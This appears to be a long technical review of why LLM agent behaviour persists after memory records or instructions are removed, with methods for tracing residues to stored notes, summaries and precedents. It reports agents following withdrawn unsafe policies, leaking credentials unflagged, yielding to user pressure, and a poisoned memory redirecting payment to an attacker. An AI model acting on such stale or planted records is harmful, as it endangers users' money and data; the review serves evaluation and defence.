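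Tallam writes that the pilot "does not establish that memory residue is the mechanism", and leaves open whether the memory carried the edit's effect forward or whether any change to the context alters replies. But the memory could carry the effect forward only if the edit had influenced its contents, which Tallam had fixed beforehand. Any real difference between the reverted and control replies is therefore a retrieval artifact.

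The drift figures fit this reading. GPT-4o mini's embedding drift was 0.149 after the revert and 0.153 with the edit alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's drift was higher after the revert, at 0.145 against 0.130. The two conditions have little in common, since the revert condition has the original description with 50 added items, while the edit-only condition has the edited description with no memory. If any sizable change to the input moved replies by about 0.15, the ratio would be near 0.8 whatever the memory contained.

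The memory also made replies shorter. With the original description restored, GPT-4o mini's replies were 64 percent shorter than the control's. Claude Haiku 4.5's were 34 percent shorter, though the edit alone had shortened them by only 11 percent. The most likely reason is that the models imitated the brief answers in the 50 items, as Xiong and colleagues' work on retrieved examples would suggest.

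This shortening inflates edit distance. Turning a 575-character reply into a 1,580-character one takes at least 1,005 insertions, or 64 percent of the longer text. At those average lengths, the difference in length alone would account for 0.64 of the 0.759 that Tallam measured. Shortening can also affect the embedding results, which Tallam gives more weight on the grounds that cosine distance, the formula used to compare embeddings, is unaffected by length. Cosine distance ignores only the length of the vectors, and a reply a third as long usually leaves out some of the advice, which can change its embedding.

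The pilot also didn't measure how much control replies vary from one another. The control's drift is zero only because Tallam compared each control reply with itself. Two separate control replies to the same task would normally differ, and using the same seed for the control and reverted replies doesn't remove that variation once their inputs differ.

Ordinary variation between control replies could be enough to push the ratio above the 0.30 threshold. GPT-4o mini's average embedding drift with edit and memory was 0.196, so if separate control replies typically differed by 0.06, an agent that had fully returned to baseline would still have a ratio of about 0.31. This variation can be measured from the pilot's data, which include three control replies per task for each model, or 30 pairs per model. Tallam has deposited the replies and their embeddings in the public archive Zenodo.

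Even with a noise floor, the ratio would not measure the direction of a change. An edit might make replies blunter, and 50 technical answers might make them read like a manual, but both sets of replies could end up 0.15 from the control. The first experiment's trait score avoids this problem because it measures movement toward the edited description. For the office agent, the share of replies that mention changed bank details would also avoid it.

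### The planned study

Tallam plans a study of 2,700 replies, covering three models, three kinds of task with ten tasks each, six conditions and five seeds. The study keeps the pilot's four conditions and adds two. One restores the original description and clears the memory. The other replaces the memory with inert filler of the same length in tokens. As of early December 2026, the results do not appear to have been published.

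Each request in this set-up consists only of a description, the memory and a task. Restoring the original description and emptying the memory therefore recreates the control's request exactly, so the revert-and-clear condition can't test whether clearing memory returns the agent to baseline.

Tallam recognizes the problem. The study's original test statistic divided drift after reverting and clearing by drift with the edit alone. That ratio will be below 1 almost automatically, because its top half is only noise. Tallam therefore added another:

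residue statistic = drift in the reverted condition / drift after reverting and clearing

The two conditions have the same description and differ only in whether the 50 items are present. Suppose drift is 0.15 in the reverted condition and 0.05 after reverting and clearing. The statistic is then 3, meaning replies with the memory are three times as far from the control as a repeated control reply is. This would show that having the memory in context changes the replies, but not whether the cause is the memory's content or its length, or whether the replies moved in the direction of the edit.

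The statistic also fails when the noise is zero, as Tallam expects with seeded OpenAI calls, because its denominator is then zero. Tallam's plan treats effectively zero values in every denominator as a sign that memory had an effect. But a perfectly repeatable model would produce the same zeros even if memory had no effect. It would be better to run the revert-and-clear condition with different seeds from the control, because this would supply the noise floor that the pilot lacks.

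Comparing the memory with filler would help separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. But if the study reuses the 50 prepared items, none of its six conditions can reveal a lesson learned under the edited description. Detecting one would require comparing two copies of an agent that write their own memories, one under the edited description and the other under the original. Neither of Tallam's experiments includes this comparison.

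### Withdrawing pressure within a conversation

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports a withdrawal experiment with several of the controls that the pilot lacked. The experiment used no memory store, so any lingering effect came from the earlier conversation still in context. A simulated user pressed a model more and more insistently to accept a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked it to ignore the pressure and answer factually. Shnaidman compared the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer with the probability it assigned in a clean conversation. Measuring the probabilities directly avoids the noise of sampled replies.

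The experiment tested seven open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set. After the request to ignore the pressure, the probability of the wrong answer was still 0.303 higher on average than in a clean conversation. Neutral conversations used to control for length produced a difference of −0.007, so length does not explain the increase. When the conversation mentioned the false answer but no user advocated it, the remaining increase was between 0.046 and 0.165.

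Shnaidman doesn't report a hysteresis ratio, but the published averages are enough to calculate one for four of the models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the smallest model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.166 in a clean conversation, 0.897 under pressure and 0.665 after the reset. The probability therefore rose by 0.731 under pressure and was still 0.499 above its starting value after the reset, a ratio of 0.68, which matches Tallam's by coincidence. A larger model from the same family has a ratio of 0.01 on the same questions, and another model reaches 0.80 on harder academic questions. Because the ratio varies this much across models and tasks, Tallam's 0.68 is not an estimate of how agents behave in general.

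Telling the model to disregard the pressure rarely restored its behavior. A reset request, a retraction by the user and a stronger system instruction each met Shnaidman's strict test of recovery in 2 of the 14 combinations, and asking the model to verify its own answer met it in 3. Removing the pressure from the context worked in all 14. In five combinations with large residues, Shnaidman also removed the pressure gradually. The average residue was 0.462 with the full history, 0.278 with only the mildest pressure left, and 0.001 with none.

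Shnaidman notes that the histories also contained the model's own answers, so some of the residue may come from the model staying consistent with them. Likewise, if the office agent is still in a conversation from the fast fortnight, its earlier curt approvals there could sustain the behavior even after the manager's retraction.

### The same removal with different text left behind

Whether any residue appears can depend on what remains in the context. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a software fault, the agent received its persona instructions only on the first turn of a session, but it still had the conversation history on later turns. One day Paul answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else.

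Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault and varied what came before the test message. After a single automated status check, 8 of 10 agents treated Paul as a separate person. After a conversation with a human with many references to the persona, none of 20 did. The software had removed the same instruction in both cases, but its effect lasted only where the remaining history supported it. When Fraile Navarro restored the instruction within a conversation, all 5 agents tested went back to speaking as Paul.

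The result also depended on the test message. When it did not address the agent as Paul, none of 10 agents without the instruction showed an obvious problem. But all 10 identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were. An evaluator who tested only ordinary conversation would have concluded that removing the instruction changed nothing.

### Withdrawn rules that stay in memory

Some memory systems keep a withdrawn rule and mark it as invalid. This preserves a record for audits, but the mark helps only if it affects what the agent receives. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five such systems with nine pairs of records. In most pairs, an old policy permitted a harmful action and its replacement prohibited it. For example, the old policy might let a single reviewer approve a software release. Nine models then chose between a safe and an unsafe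 action, ten times per scenario.

Two of the five systems returned both the withdrawn record and its replacement, and ranked the withdrawn one first in every scenario. Agents using these systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40 percent of trials. They received only the text of each record, without dates or invalid marks, so they had no metadata showing which policy was current. In five of the nine scenarios, the agent's standing instructions also prohibited the unsafe action.

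This is better evidence than Tallam's pilot that stored content can still affect behavior after it is withdrawn, because the unsafe action was the one the old record permitted. But Shen and colleagues supplied the conflicting policies themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would form such a record from experience. The office agent could also have conflicting records if its software saved the manager's withdrawal as a new note and kept the old one.

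An agent that keeps its memory after an instruction is removed might do better with no memory at all. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks whose rules reversed while the old records stayed available. After the reversal, simulated agents that kept every record succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for those with no memory. The simulation used fixed programs instead of a language model, so these rates do not predict how a real agent would perform. They illustrate that old records do net harm when the probability of retrieving an outdated record, multiplied by the probability of following it, exceeds the benefit from the records that are still valid.

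Measuring that condition in a real agent requires checking retrieval and behavior separately. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) corrects an old answer, stops all writing to memory and then asks 30 questions in a row. It records whether the memory system still supplies the old information and whether the agent's answers still follow it.

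## How can evaluators separate what is stored from how it is retrieved?

An evaluator who can copy and edit the memory store can test what causes a residue, rather than guess from the agent's behavior alone. Suppose the company gives an evaluator this access to the office agent, which still omits some warnings about changed bank details after the manager has withdrawn the order to act fast. The evaluator can change one part of the system at a time, run the same probes on each version, and see which change brings the warnings back.

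### Taking memory away

The easiest test is to start a fresh session with the same snapshot. If the warnings return, earlier turns of the old conversation were suppressing them. The evaluator should copy the store before closing the old conversation, because the software may save a summary when that conversation closes, which would give the fresh session an extra record.

If the residual behavior persists, running the agent without memory shows whether that behavior depends on memory. If the agent still omits the warnings when nothing is retrieved, the cause is something else, such as an altered payment template, a leftover standing instruction or a change to the model. If the warnings return, some part of the memory system was responsible, possibly the text that introduces the records.

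Switching off retrieval is a narrower test. The search returns nothing, but the agent still receives whatever else the memory system puts into its context, such as a heading for past examples or a file of long-term notes that loads in every session. If the office agent gives its warnings in the no-memory run but not with search switched off, the old preference is probably in the text that loads automatically, and deleting searchable records would not help.

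Even if interfering with memory changes an agent's behavior, the agent may not be using the fact the evaluator has in mind. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studied robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. In one setting, reading memory modestly raised the success rate. But replacing the memory's contents changed outcomes only 0.5 to 1 percentage point more often than rearranging them, a gap that chance could explain. The study therefore could not establish that the robots relied on the fact the task required.

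### Replacing the lesson and keeping the rest

Removing a record also shortens the context, so an evaluator usually learns more by replacing it. The replacement can be a neutral record, which is ordinary text on a subject that should not affect the task, or meaningless filler of the same length. If the office agent's warnings return when neutral records replace the old ones, the content of the old records was suppressing the warnings. If the warnings return with neutral records but not with filler, the filler is probably disrupting the agent in its own way and is a poor control.

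Dabas and colleagues compared agents with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories in 105 simulated professional tasks. In one task, an agent must merge a large catalog for a user who likes to skim novels. The agent should choose a comprehensive check of the data, but the memories about skimming may lead it to choose a quick one. Over five trials per task, Dabas and colleagues counted how often the agent moved from its no-memory choice to a worse one for each critical setting.

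The rate was 33 to 78 points higher with biased memories than with neutral ones, depending on the model. This gap measures the effect of the biased content, because subtracting the neutral rate removes both the effect of having memories at all and the variation between runs, which can occur even without memories.

The biased memories could still have affected behavior through particular words, because the model that wrote them had seen the task. Dabas and colleagues tested this by pairing each task with biased memories written for a different task about the same trait. These memories shared no terms with the new request or its settings. The effect kept 85 percent of its size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 percent in GPT-5.4. An evaluator should therefore reword a lesson as well as replace it. If the office agent recovers after the evaluator changes "decisive" to "firm", the lesson's effect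 depends heavily on its wording.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced records in repeated social dilemmas, games in which players can gain by betraying one another but do better overall by cooperating. They tested seven models in four games. Showing the agents more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In a trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2 percent of the time when shown two past rounds and 9.5 percent when shown 80.

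A longer history contains more text and usually more betrayals. To separate the effect of length from that of the betrayals, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds and replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested this way. It recovered less when they left more real rounds in place.

The experiment shows that content matters when length is constant, but not that length is harmless. Seventy-eight rounds of cooperation set a strong precedent, which could outweigh a harmful effect of length. Records of an unrelated game would have been a more neutral replacement. The agents also kept playing, so one cooperative choice could encourage the next, and this feedback may explain some of the recovery. A fixed probe with no further play would rule out this feedback.

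Replacing stored content sometimes shows that the content hardly matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested four systems that store experience from past tasks, either as full records of the agent's steps or as short summaries of lessons. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only summaries. Removing them lowered its success rate on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting the summaries, or replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. Almost any text in that position preserved the benefit, which is the pattern of a retrieval artifact.

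Full records gave a different result in two other systems, where replacing them with records from unrelated tasks usually hurt performance about as much as removing them. So did deleting the records and leaving only the line that introduced them. By analogy, the office agent's complete email threads from the fast fortnight could affect it more than a one-line summary of the manager's preference.

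The summaries in ReasoningBank and the preferences in Dabas and colleagues' study were both short, but only the content of the preferences had a strong effect. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. An agent can take different steps and still complete a task, so a success rate can miss a change in behavior. Zhao and colleagues also found that many summaries were vague, and that models could often succeed using what they had learned in training. To detect a lasting change, an evaluator should measure the specific behavior the lesson concerns.

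*Is this machine playing?* (2026) did this with agents that kept written notes during 30 hours of activity. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, starting with only 12 blocks. Almost all of the 13 agents discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the experimenters erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. This was only one agent with five runs per goal, but the unaffected goals are a useful control, because general damage to the agent's memory would probably have lowered those scores too.

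### Choosing what the agent receives

An evaluator can also skip the search step and insert chosen records directly into the session context. This measures a record's effect once retrieved, separately from the chance of retrieving it. If inserting the record attached to the Portuguese supplier makes the office agent omit warnings for other suppliers, the lesson can still change the agent's behavior there, and it has no effect in normal use only because the search step doesn't retrieve it.

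*The Compliance Trap* (2026) uses direct insertion to study how web agents respond to memories over several steps. Each inserted passage gives helpful guidance, gives plausible but wrong guidance, or concerns a different task on the same website. The experimenters keep the passage fixed and show it to the agent only at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the first few actions. Comparing these conditions separates memories that change the agent's first step from those that must stay visible, and shows whether the agent can recover from a bad start.

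Evaluators should insert the record as the system stored it, which may differ from what the user said. Dabas and colleagues had a simulated user express preferences in conversation while one of three memory systems decided what to store and retrieve. The effect persisted, and the systems often removed the personal context, turning a remark about everyday life into a general directive. An evaluator who inserted only the original remark would miss the effect of that rewriting.

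Evaluators can test what happens after retrieval by holding the retrieved text constant. Fan and colleagues did this when testing their extra step that organizes facts by validity. They built each store once, then compared answers written with that step to answers written with a matched control step. Both steps received the same retrieved text and conversation transcript, so the difference in accuracy reflects the organizing of the facts. For the office agent, the evaluator can save the records retrieved at baseline and after removal, then supply each set to the same model, because a live search might return different records between runs.

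### Changing the order of events or records

Shuffling the history and rebuilding the store tests whether the order of events affects what the agent stores. If shuffling puts the manager's withdrawal before the instruction to act fast, a system that keeps only the latest preference would wrongly store the instruction to act fast. Shuffling only the retrieved records leaves the store unchanged and tests whether the agent gives more weight to records in certain positions.

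In Shen and colleagues' experiment with withdrawn policies, two systems ranked the old policy above its replacement in every scenario. Swapping the two policies would have tested how much of the unsafe behavior came from their order. If the agents had then chosen safely, better ranking could have solved the problem without deleting anything.

### Moving the store

The evaluator can copy the store into a fresh agent with the original instructions, files and tools. If this agent also omits the warnings, the store is sufficient to cause the behavior. To test whether the later records are necessary, the evaluator can put the baseline store into the old agent. If the old agent still omits the warnings, the cause is probably in its files, tools or instructions.

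Moving a memory store to another model tests whether the store's effect depends on the model that wrote it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) had two models each build a store, then gave each model a frozen, read-only copy of the other's. It compared each model's results with that same model's results without memory. A comparison with the model that built the store would have mixed the effect of the memory with differences in ability between the two models.

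The study also examined tasks that the receiving model had failed four times without memory, but that the other model had solved while building its store. The store should contain something useful for these tasks, but selecting them this way creates a bias. A model that solves a task 15 percent of the time has about an even chance of failing four times in a row. The receiving model would therefore solve some of these tasks on new attempts without memory, so the evaluator should repeat the no-memory runs after selecting the tasks.

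A memory store usually keeps some of its effect when it is moved to another model. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with memories written by another model than with none, but best with their own. This suggests that part of the benefit came from content any model could use and part from a match between the model and its own memories.

Transferred memories may also convey something less specific than the original lesson. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) moved memories from one set of questions to another and found that they often made agents more cautious without improving their decisions about which questions they could answer. If the office agent's store makes another agent curt but that agent still gives its payment warnings, the evaluator has reproduced a general tendency, not the lesson under test.

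### Fixed probes on a growing memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used several of these controls to study how growing memory affects safety. They gave eight memory designs about 4,000 simulated messages from a medical practice, a similar number from a university registrar, and real Enron mail. Every 200 interactions, they ran the same 40 probes with and without memory.

A reply counted as a memory-induced violation if an automated judge found it unsafe, the paired no-memory reply was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record. On the simulated messages, the violation rate rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 with broad search but often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 with the recent-only buffer. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, but the designs ranked in the same order.

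Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes that had already caused a violation in a pilot with at least one memory design, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. A random set of probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

In the same study, shuffling the history in blocks of 50 messages, while preserving the order inside each block, left the rise largely intact. The full shuffle weakened it considerably in the tree-based design but left it strong in several others. The rise therefore seems to come mainly from accumulated content, and the order of nearby messages matters more for some designs than others.

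A correct record can still do harm if the agent retrieves it for the wrong person. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an assistant answers a question from one diabetic patient using another patient's treatment history. Restricting each search to the right patient would address the cause. Deleting the record would be a poor remedy, because it is accurate and the practice may need it.

The reported rates are probably too high. Human reviewers checked 161 replies that the automated procedure had labeled memory-induced violations and agreed with only 81 of the labels. They agreed with 62 percent for the medical practice and 29 percent for the registrar. If the same percentages held throughout the study, a reported rate of 0.4 would correspond to about 0.25 for the medical practice and 0.12 for the registrar.

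Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise the rates evenly and so cannot create an upward trend. This is plausible for the most common error, in which the judge flagged standard office practice. It is less certain for the 26 disagreements in which the judge treated a user's own data as a leak, since a larger memory may return such data more often. Counting false alarms separately at each memory size would show whether they increase as memory grows.

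Comparing one reply with memory to one without it also leaves some random variation. If an agent gives an unsafe reply 20 percent of the time whether or not it has memory, 16 percent of independent pairs will have an unsafe reply with memory and a safe reply without it. Requiring the unsafe content to be traceable to a record should exclude many of these pairs, and repeating each run would show how many remain.

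Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that adding developer conversations made file-based agents leak credentials more often. They detected leaks without an automated judge, by placing unique strings in credential files and searching for them in the agents' replies, new files and tool logs. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's leak rate leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on another platform, SecLaw, so the same model can react differently depending on the software around it. No agent flagged the unsafe behavior.

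### Tracing a reply to one record

Once an evaluator knows that memory is responsible for a behavior, paired runs with and without a particular record can help identify which record is involved. *ConMem* uses paired runs to decide whether a system should store a candidate memory at all. It generates replies with and without the memory for three probes: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed and using it could cause harm. For the office agent's old preference, the probes could be writing a summary for the manager, calculating an invoice total, and handling a suspicious payment after the manager has withdrawn the preference.

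ConMem uses one automated judge to compare the quality of two replies, one that used the memory and one that didn't, without labels showing which is which. A second judge checks whether the agent used the memory and whether it changed the reply. Without the second judge, ConMem's score for classifying 1,079 candidate memories fell from 65.3 to 52.4 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to memories worth storing and memories to reject. An evaluator who credits every difference between two replies to the memory will therefore make many mistakes.

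Even the full method correctly rejected only 39 percent of the memories that users did not want stored and 13 percent of memories that would be misapplied in the wrong context. The same weakness could affect tests of a residue, because three probes may easily miss the situation in which an old preference causes problems.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful behavior to records that an agent has already retrieved. It returns the agent to its state just before an action and continues the task twice with the same model, tools, environment and random seed. The first run uses the original records, and in the second a language model neutralizes one record by removing the suspected harmful instruction and keeping the harmless facts. *DriftGuard* then checks whether the agent's next action changed and whether neutralizing the record prevented an attack or policy violation,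 or allowed the agent to complete its task.

In one airline-booking example, the agent retrieves five memories, including one that directs payment to an attacker. An evaluator who only read the records would have picked the wrong one, because that record looks routine and a harmless one looks suspicious. Only neutralizing the routine-looking record prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

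Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote, because retrieval and the order of records can still vary. Voting reduces random error but does not remove it. If two continuations with identical records led to different actions 30 percent of the time, a majority of three comparisons would still report a change about 22 percent of the time. Evaluators could measure this baseline error by running the same comparison with the original records on both sides.

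### Records that act together

Removing one record at a time can miss most of an effect when several records carry the same lesson. Suppose the office agent has two notes, one that the manager wants decisive answers and one that the team dislikes caveats. Suppose also that it mentions changed bank details in 80 percent of replies with neither note, 50 percent with either one, and 45 percent with both. Removing one of the two notes raises the share by only 5 points, while removing both raises it by 35.

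If F is the share of replies that mention the changed details, and A and B are the two notes, the interaction is

F(A, B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(neither) = 45 − 50 − 50 + 80 = 25

If the two effects had added up, the share with both notes would have been 20 percent. It is 25 points higher because the second note mostly repeats the first. Dabas and colleagues varied the proportion of biased memories and found evidence of this kind of overlap, since even a small proportion could produce nearly the maximum effect. Removing half of the biased memories might therefore change very little.

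Records that are harmless separately can also cause a problem together. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. A memory system summarizes these amounts as a range for European staff, and the agent later promises a third employee £20,000. Neither email contains that promise, and deleting both would leave the summary in place.

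Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their single-record tests do not capture such interactions. Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since four retrieved records have 16 subsets and ten have 1,024. Evaluators can instead neutralize all the records on a topic together, then restore them in groups to find which ones bring the behavior back.

Deleting a record can also change which others the agent retrieves. If the search returns the top five records and one of them is deleted, it will return the sixth instead. That record might be a cautious one that restores the warnings, or another note against caveats that keeps them suppressed. Rewriting the stored record can have the same effect, because the new text may no longer match the query.

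To measure the effect of a record's text, the evaluator should keep the retrieved list fixed and replace the text after the search. To predict the effect of deleting the record, the evaluator should delete it from a copy of the store and run the search normally. The results may differ, and an operator deciding how to repair the agent needs the result of the deletion test.

### Matching explanations to results

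The evaluator should run the fresh-session and no-memory tests before testing individual records, because these two tests can rule out whole groups of explanations with little effort. The table gives the expected results when one explanation accounts for the entire residue. When several apply, each test may remove only part of it. A clean copy is an agent with its baseline instructions, files and memory.

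| Explanation | What removes the residue | What leaves it in place | What reproduces it in a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover session context | A fresh session | Switching off memory in the old conversation | Adding the old conversation |
| Stored lesson | A no-memory run, or matched text in place of the lesson | A fresh session | Inserting the record, or moving the store if the search finds it |
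| Amount or mere presence of text | A no-memory run | Neutral records of the same length | Inserting neutral records of that length |
| Selection of other records | Supplying the records retrieved at baseline | Replacing only the lesson | Inserting the other records now retrieved |
| Style of the records | Rewriting them in the baseline style | Different content in the same style | Inserting unrelated records in that style |
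| Order of retrieved records | Restoring the baseline order | Replacing the lesson but keeping the order | Putting its own records in the new order |
| Stored lesson that the probes do not retrieve | No residue appears on these probes | Not applicable | Inserting the record directly |
| Altered files, tools or standing instructions | Restoring them | A no-memory run | Making the same alteration, but not moving the store |
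| Changed model | Returning to the earlier model | A no-memory run | Running the clean copy on the new model |
| No durable change | No removal needed | All fresh-session differences stay within the noise floor | Nothing, beyond the noise floor |

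## Why can a change survive the deletion of the memory that caused it?

Suppose the evaluator traces the office agent's missing warnings to one stored note, "the manager wants decisive answers without caveats". The operator deletes the note, but a week later the agent still approves an invoice without mentioning the changed bank details. The agent may have written other text while it was using the note, and some of that text may still lead it to leave out warnings. This is more likely than a change in the model itself.

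Agents write much of their memory from older memory, because the model that writes a new record usually also sees retrieved ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test run in which this process produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The manager's order could pass from a conversation into a note, then into a monthly summary, and then into a general rule. The agent could then follow the rule in dozens of replies and build it into a template. Deleting any one of these leaves the others in place.

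### From a conversation to a note

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a saved note affects an agent's answers after the conversation that produced it is deleted, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They ran 1,600 tasks on sixteen models and two agent platforms, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a scripted user makes a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The software then wipes the conversation, and the agent answers three neutral questions in a fresh session. In one task, the user insists that it is never right to discard belongings and recommends cataloging every item instead. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later requests a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalog everything.

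The agent decides whether to save the claim. Its later answers relied on the claim 68.1 percent of the time when it had saved the claim and 35.6 percent of the time when it had saved nothing. The lower figure is above zero because some questions invite such an answer anyway. Both figures average four measures, such as whether the agent sided with the claim and whether it treated the claim as fact.

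This comparison directly tests whether the change lasts. Neither group of agents could see the first chat during the follow-up, so leftover session context cannot explain a difference between the groups. The runs without a note also show how often the questions alone produce the behavior, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show.

However, the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. An agent may be more likely to save a plausible claim, and also more likely to agree with it even without a note. The difference between the groups was 32.5 points overall, 28.4 points among runs of the same task, and 25.3 points among runs of the same model and platform, so selection seems to explain only a minor part of it. The model that judged the answers could also see the agent's saved notes, which may have made it more likely to detect the claim's influence when there was a note. Hiding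 the notes from the judge would solve this.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of saving directly. A strong instruction against saving cut the share of Hermes-Agent runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 percent for one model, MiniMax-M3, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3 to 29.3 percent. This supports the view that notes cause the behavior, but reliance fell by more than the drop in saving can explain. The reported rates imply that a saved note raised this model's reliance by about 23 points, so preventing saving in 8.6 percent of runs should have lowered overall reliance by only 2 points, not 6. The instruction probably also changed the wording of the notes that agents still wrote, since fewer of those notes overstated the claim.

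These notes are hard to find when the agent overstates the claim it saves. In 38.8 percent of runs across all models, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, and in 25.0 percent it dropped any sign that the claim came from the user. An evaluator who searches the store for the manager's own words could therefore miss the note. Asking the agent to delete the note is also unreliable. After the user asked MiniMax-M3 over two turns to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, although the agent relied on them less.

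### From a note to a summary

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested whether deleting a message also removes the information a summary has taken from it. They planted random codes in chat histories, in sentences such as "my private session token is [code]". After deleting the codes in several ways, they questioned the agent to see if it would reveal them. The table shows how often it revealed them when the memory system also kept a summary of key facts.

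| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Original message only | 21% | 22% |
| Original message, with the summary rewritten from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| All copies removed | 0% | 0% |
| All copies replaced with a redaction mark | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, about four out of five codes were not recovered after the deletion, mostly because the summaries had already lost them. Where a summary had kept a code, deleting the original message had essentially no effect on recovery. When the system stored only raw messages, the same deletion reduced recovery from 79 percent to zero with Gemma.

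The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories and counted only exact copies of a code. Unlike a random code, the manager's preference can survive in many wordings. A summary that describes the team as "fast-moving and direct" could preserve some of the preference's effect, and a search for the original text would miss it.

A lesson can even survive when no single record contains it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had seen a secret before the original record was deleted, and compared them with matched agents that had never seen it. In the main test, a summary still contained the secret word for word. A single question recovered it from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from the matched agents. In another test, no complete copy remained, but separate records held the secret's parts and a public rule explained how to combine them.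 Three models reconstructed the secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases. The office agent might have one record saying that the manager reads only the first sentence of a reply, and another saying that the first sentence should contain only the decision. Together these would make the agent less likely to include warnings, although neither record mentions them.

### Replies that become precedents

Suppose the software turns the summary into a rule, "leave caveats out of approvals", and the agent handles forty invoices under it. If the rule is then deleted, forty approvals without caveats remain in the store, where the agent can still retrieve them. Xiong and colleagues call agents' tendency to reproduce retrieved outputs "experience-following", and they tested how it affects errors over a long series of tasks.

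The experiment used three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network attacks. Each agent started with a small set of stored examples and was tested under three conditions, in which it added nothing, added every completed task, or added only the tasks it had done correctly. The driving agent succeeded 40.5 percent of the time with its fixed examples, 32.5 percent when it stored every task, and 50.9 percent when it stored only correct ones. The health-records agent showed the same pattern, with 16.9, 13.0 and 38.9 percent. The network agent's results varied much less, at 60.3, 60.0 and 63.3 percent.

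A growing memory could hurt performance for reasons other than its errors. To test whether the errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's recorded output in each with the correct path. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and when it stored everything, this advantage grew over the run. Since the retrieved tasks were the same in both versions, the errors in the records must have caused the gap. This test resembles the matched-text control for a stored lesson, but it uses records of the agent's own past work.

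An error that persists because the agent copies its own earlier replies can still fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent never gives curt replies without a curt precedent, but copies one 90 percent of the time. If each reply is the only precedent for the next, then starting from one curt reply, the chance of another falls to about 35 percent after ten more replies. The habit would persist indefinitely only if the agent copied it every time or something else kept reinforcing it, such as colleagues who reward short answers.

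Removing records that led to poor results can help, but only if the system can identify those results. When Xiong and colleagues judged results against the correct answers, deleting records with a bad history raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged them, the same policy lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. The office agent is especially at risk because a system that measures success by fast approval would rate the curt replies highly and keep them.

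### A rule that grows back

The forty curt approvals can also restore the deleted rule. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. A stored rule influences the agent's actions, the software records those actions, and a later search for lessons in the records produces the same mistaken rule. They write the chance that one such search stores a faulty rule after drawing on the products of an earlier one as

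q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the search draws on a record made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the software stores that rule. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each search would have an 18 percent chance of bringing back a faulty rule, and ten independent searches would have an 86 percent chance of doing so at least once. Deleting the old rule does not by itself lower any of the three chances, because the records made under it are unchanged.

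Their remedy is to set η to zero. The agent keeps records of what it did and how each task ended, has a model write fresh advice from them when a task calls for it, and discards the advice afterward. They tested this with three models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. After ten rounds of practice, agents that discarded their advice succeeded on 59.9 percent of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only records of past tasks succeeded on 53.5 percent, those that stored only rules on 49.0 percent, and those that stored both on 49.3 percent.

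A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent stored its advice after using it. Discarding the advice was better in all four settings. The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, from 26.7 to 54.7 percent, and the smallest was for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, from 92.7 to 96.0 percent.

These results show that stored advice can be harmful, but not that errors reproduce. An agent could do worse simply because it reuses old advice on tasks the advice doesn't fit. In another of their experiments, they gave the discarding agent a fixed set of rules that GPT-5.5 had vetted, and its success at shopping fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Errors could not have reproduced within a set that gained no new rules, which suggests that reuse alone can do a lot of damage.

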